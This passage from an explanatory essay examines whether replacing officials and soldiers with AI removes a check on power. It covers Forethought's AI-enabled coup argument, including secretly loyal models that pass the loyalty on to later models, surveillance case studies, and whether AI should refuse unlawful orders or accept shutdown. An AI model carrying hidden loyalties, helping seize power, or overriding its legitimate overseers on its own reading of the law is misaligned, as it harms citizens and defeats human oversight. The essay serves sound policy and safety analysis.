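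A legislature could also require an agency that loses a case on a general point either to appeal or to stop applying the rule to anyone, and to publish the tribunal's decision in the meantime. The Australian department would then have had to choose in 2017, when Carney first ruled against it. This duty would not have helped the Dutch parents before October 2019, because the tax authority was winning its cases until then.

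## Whether replacing officials and soldiers removes a check on power

Legal rights help the person who receives a decision, but the people a government needs to carry out its decisions can also limit its power by refusing. Suppose a minister ordered the benefits agency to stop the supplement in a district that had voted for the opposition. Caseworkers would have to enter the stops, and some might refuse, work slowly or call a journalist, whereas software could enter every stop that same night.

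In *On Violence*, Hannah Arendt distinguished power, which arises when people act together, from violence, and claimed that no government had ever relied on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler, she argued, needs secret police and informers who are willing to work for him. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let "one man with a push button" kill anyone he chose. Arendt also called bureaucracy rule by nobody, but her argument implies that officials limit the ruler they serve, even if citizens can't argue with them.

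*The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), a post by Roger Berkowitz on the Amor Mundi blog, applies the passage to drones. It considers the objection that no tyrant is fully independent because people still have to build, program and maintain the machines. Berkowitz replies that programmers and electricians can justify their jobs much more easily than people who arrest or kill dissenters. A programmer may also have finished months before the order to fire and never hear of it, while a soldier who receives the order can see the crowd. But engineers can strike, so a ruler who depends on a few hundred of them hasn't eliminated the human factor.

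### AI staff loyal to one leader

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop a modern version of the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which also covers the engineers. It has five steps:

1. Every ruler depends on many people. Soldiers supply force, civil servants carry out policy and workers keep the economy running.
2. These people can refuse orders, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical ones has checked rulers throughout history.
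3. AI systems and robots could eventually do all of this work, including designing and building more machines.
4. Developers could make those systems loyal to one person or a small group.
5. That leader could then seize power, and keep it, without anyone else's cooperation.

The first two steps have some historical support. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience them. Forethought says this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The remaining steps are forecasts, which Forethought illustrates with invented scenarios. In April 2025, it thought these steps would require AI far more capable than any that existed then.

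Forethought expects armies and the public to demand machines that obey the law, which would make the fourth step less likely, but it doubts this pressure would always succeed. A head of state often commands the armed forces, and so has a legitimate reason to want obedient machines. In one scenario, developers train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. During a war, the military could also deploy the machines before anyone had tested them properly. The leader wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

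An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could replace its researchers with obedient AI systems and order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, including some that the army later buys. Human researchers might have noticed and objected, so replacing them could remove a check on power long before the army replaces any soldiers.

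After a coup, strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs. The leader could even replace the coup's supporters, which gives potential supporters a reason to hesitate.

### Changing an administration at once

A leader who never attempts a coup could still gain from replacing civil servants with automated systems. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, describe the civil service as ballast. A new president's orders often have no real effect until they change what officials do, and most of the many officials stay in their jobs when presidents leave. Firing and replacing tens of thousands of people is a huge undertaking, but a president could change an automated administration's instructions immediately. They warn that a single new prompt could make a welfare programme systematically favour one group over another.

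At the benefits agency, the minister might be able to target the opposition's district by changing one number, and no caseworker would have to agree to the change or know about it. If 10,000 honest claimants lived in that district, lowering the fraud model's threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 only there would raise the number of false flags from about 100 to 500.

Schneier and Sanders were responding to the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, which had reportedly begun running sensitive government data through AI to look for savings. An official quoted in The Washington Post said its ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". The official's statement is evidence only of an ambition, and Schneier and Sanders's examples of sudden policy changes are hypothetical.

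Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that there is also a democratic case for faster change. Voters who elect a government to raise the supplement won't want officials to delay the increase because they think it too generous. Resistance from officials slows good orders as well as bad ones. Its main benefit is that it gives courts, parliament and the press time to respond, and a legal waiting period before major software changes could provide some of the same benefit.

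Automation can also make abuse easier to prove. A minister's spoken instruction to caseworkers may leave no record, but a changed threshold does if the agency has to keep every version of its software. Caputo's proposed dossier would contain that record. The district's claimants would still need someone independent to review it before their rent was due.

### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

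Governments can use AI against their citizens without fully automating their staff. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems across ten stages, from the original idea to the current state. They searched public sources such as investigations, audits, procurement notices and official statements for features that helped governments coerce people, escape accountability, control information, punish dissent in advance or exclude minorities.

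| System | Where | Use | One feature the study identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Tracking number plates | Police have to log a reason for each search, but often give a vague one |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Operators have wide discretion, and procedures vary |
| Smart Check | Amsterdam | Checking welfare applications | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often in early tests |
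| Lavender | Gaza | Recommending targets to the Israeli army | Analysts reportedly skipped required checks |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Monitoring Uyghurs | It combines police data with medical, utility and other records |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by facial recognition | Police used it to detain protesters |

Sania and colleagues found no clear division between democracies and autocracies in these features, though they had expected one. The systems also did not have to be advanced. The Xinjiang platform collects data with sophisticated cameras but reportedly uses simple rules to select people for detention.

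Some safeguards existed only in name. The Israeli army said its analysts verified that each of Lavender's targets met the criteria of international law and the army's own directives. According to investigative reports, the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was male. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man wrongly identified as a militant. The study reports a 10% error margin in the system's identifications.

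Public systems can also acquire new purposes. Sfera began as a convenient way to pay for the metro, but by 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 people for taking part in protests. Some Moscow residents who had protested before said the police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun. Russia's law on biometric data exempts law enforcement from its restrictions.

Unlike the coup scenarios, the study is based on documented events, but it can't show how often AI leads to such abuses. Sania and colleagues chose six systems with enough public information in English, and left the features that might protect people for later work. The cases also don't test what happens when machines replace officials, because people still used the systems' results to search, investigate, detain or attack. The study documents people cooperating with these systems, sometimes after abandoning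 the checks they were supposed to make.

### When the draft becomes the decision

A leader who replaces officials with automated systems may also lose control. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that a ruler can keep the right to decide while real power passes to whoever selects the information and drafts the options.

Niu's closest historical parallel comes from Ming China. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to keep all executive power for himself. No emperor could deal with every report from the provinces, so secretaries came to attach a slip with a suggested reply to each one. The emperor could approve the suggestion in red ink or write a different reply. Approving took a moment, but writing a different reply meant working through the matter again, so he usually approved the secretaries' drafts.

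Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs gained power by controlling which reports reached the emperor first. Niu compares them to search software that selects a few documents to give a language model. The user sees a fluent summary but not the documents the software left out.

Suppose the minister asks an AI system what to do about false fraud flags. It drafts a paper comparing thresholds of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, and the minister picks one. The claimants' association wants the agency to stop scoring people altogether, but the paper doesn't include that option. Human civil servants narrow choices too, as the Ming secretaries did. A minister can at least ask another department for a second opinion, although this would be less useful if every department used the same model.

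Niu complicates the last step of Forethought's argument. A leader without human staff would depend on machines, and on anyone who could influence them, to know what was happening in the country. That dependence limits the leader without giving the public any power, because people who secretly shape the drafts don't answer to voters either.

Niu also tests whether digital administration makes failures less visible, using data on ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's score for online public services was 0.1 higher on a 0-to-1 scale, the chance that a public database recorded any AI failure there the next year was about ten percentage points lower. The score had no clear relationship with the number of recorded failures per person. The lower chance of a recorded failure could mean that efficient agencies deal with complaints before they become public, but Niu accepts that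 these countries may simply be safer. The main result is of borderline statistical significance, and the database covers AI failures in general, so the result is weak evidence about what reaches a minister.

### Control by whom

In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which addresses the danger that AI will escape human control. Its premise is that "people matter more than AI" (Reece, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, Reuters, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027, and it aims to ensure that people keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety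 concerns mount*, 2026). Keeping that control would presumably require models that accept shutdown.

The power to shut a model down would help if the model started doing something nobody wanted. The coup argument instead concerns a model that does exactly what one person wants. A robot army that obeyed a single head of state, and shut down whenever he ordered it to, would be completely under human control. The people facing it would need to know which humans could give it orders and who could overrule them.

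Human control exists when somebody can direct or stop a system, and it can be complete without any plural oversight. Plural oversight can also exist without control, since an auditor, an ombudsman and a parliamentary committee might all examine the benefit software and publish different criticisms without being able to stop it from cutting off the cleaner's payment that night.

An agency can try to allow quick shutdown in an emergency while still limiting one person's control. The benefits agency could let its director switch off the fraud model in an emergency without anyone's approval, but require the auditor's approval to change the model's rules or switch it back on. Forethought suggests similar arrangements for autonomous weapons. Several senior officials could have to approve an order to a large group of machines, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Or many junior officers could each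 command a small group, so that a general would still have to persuade people. On Pettit's account of domination, such checks matter even if the current director or general is trustworthy.

### Officials who comply

The people who carry out a ruler's orders may be a weaker check on power than Arendt and Forethought suggest. Lavender's analysts reportedly cut their reviews short to meet performance standards, and many of Robodebt's staff processed debt notices without a proper review. In both cases people went along with a system that could do serious harm, so a ruler may be able to get compliance through deadlines and targets without replacing people with robots. However, neither case shows people obeying an order they knew to be criminal.

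Officials can check a minister's power even if most of them comply with orders. Suppose 200 caseworkers receive an order from the minister, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it to a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If the order instead goes to 200 copies of one AI model that has the same 2% chance of reporting it, and all the copies respond alike, the chance that at least one reports it is still 2%.

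Real caseworkers influence one another, so the first figure is too high. People are less likely to refuse when they expect everyone else to obey, and Forethought notes that coups often succeed by making success look inevitable. A leak may achieve little by itself, as Robodebt's whistleblower found. But officials differ in their consciences, careers and friends, and a minister can't be sure how all of them will react. Buying models from several independent companies, as Forethought recommends for the military, might preserve some of that uncertainty.

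### AI that refuses

Developers could instead train the AI systems that replace officials and soldiers to refuse unlawful orders. Forethought recommends this, and also recommends that they alert several independent bodies if anyone asks for help with a coup. The benefit software could refuse to stop payments in the opposition's district, and could notify the auditor, the ombudsman and a parliamentary committee. It can't be threatened with dismissal, so in this respect it might be more dependable than a frightened caseworker.

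A model may not follow a written rule. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models and shapes their training, but it acknowledges that their behaviour may not always match. A leader could also present an illegal order as lawful, perhaps with an AI-drafted legal opinion, or divide it into tasks that each look harmless.

Someone therefore has to settle what the law means in doubtful cases, and Forethought finds problems with each candidate. Following the intentions of whoever wrote the model's rules would give those writers too much power. If the model always deferred to a court or committee, its members could stage a coup, whereas soldiers today would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the government's powers without any basis. A model that interpreted the law for itself might accept a loophole that no reasonable person would. Forethought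 mainly recommends testing models on a very large number of strange cases in advance. It also suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any uprising, which would preserve Arendt's check in the situation where a tyrant would most want to remove it.

Letting AI refuse illegal orders also conflicts with making it fully controllable. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants its models to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Usually a model can do both, but in an attempted coup the person giving the illegal order may also be the person entitled to oversee the model. Obeying would then help the coup, but a model that may disobey whenever it thinks an order is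 illegal could misread the law and resist a legitimate government.

Part of the conflict disappears if a model may refuse to act but must still accept shutdown. The benefit software could refuse to stop the district's payments, but the director could still switch the software off. The director could then install an obedient version, so the agency would need outside approval for any replacement. The agency would also have to decide what happens to payments while the software is off. If they stop, the director can cut off the district, and everyone else, by switching off the software. A standing instruction to the bank to repeat last month's payments would prevent that.
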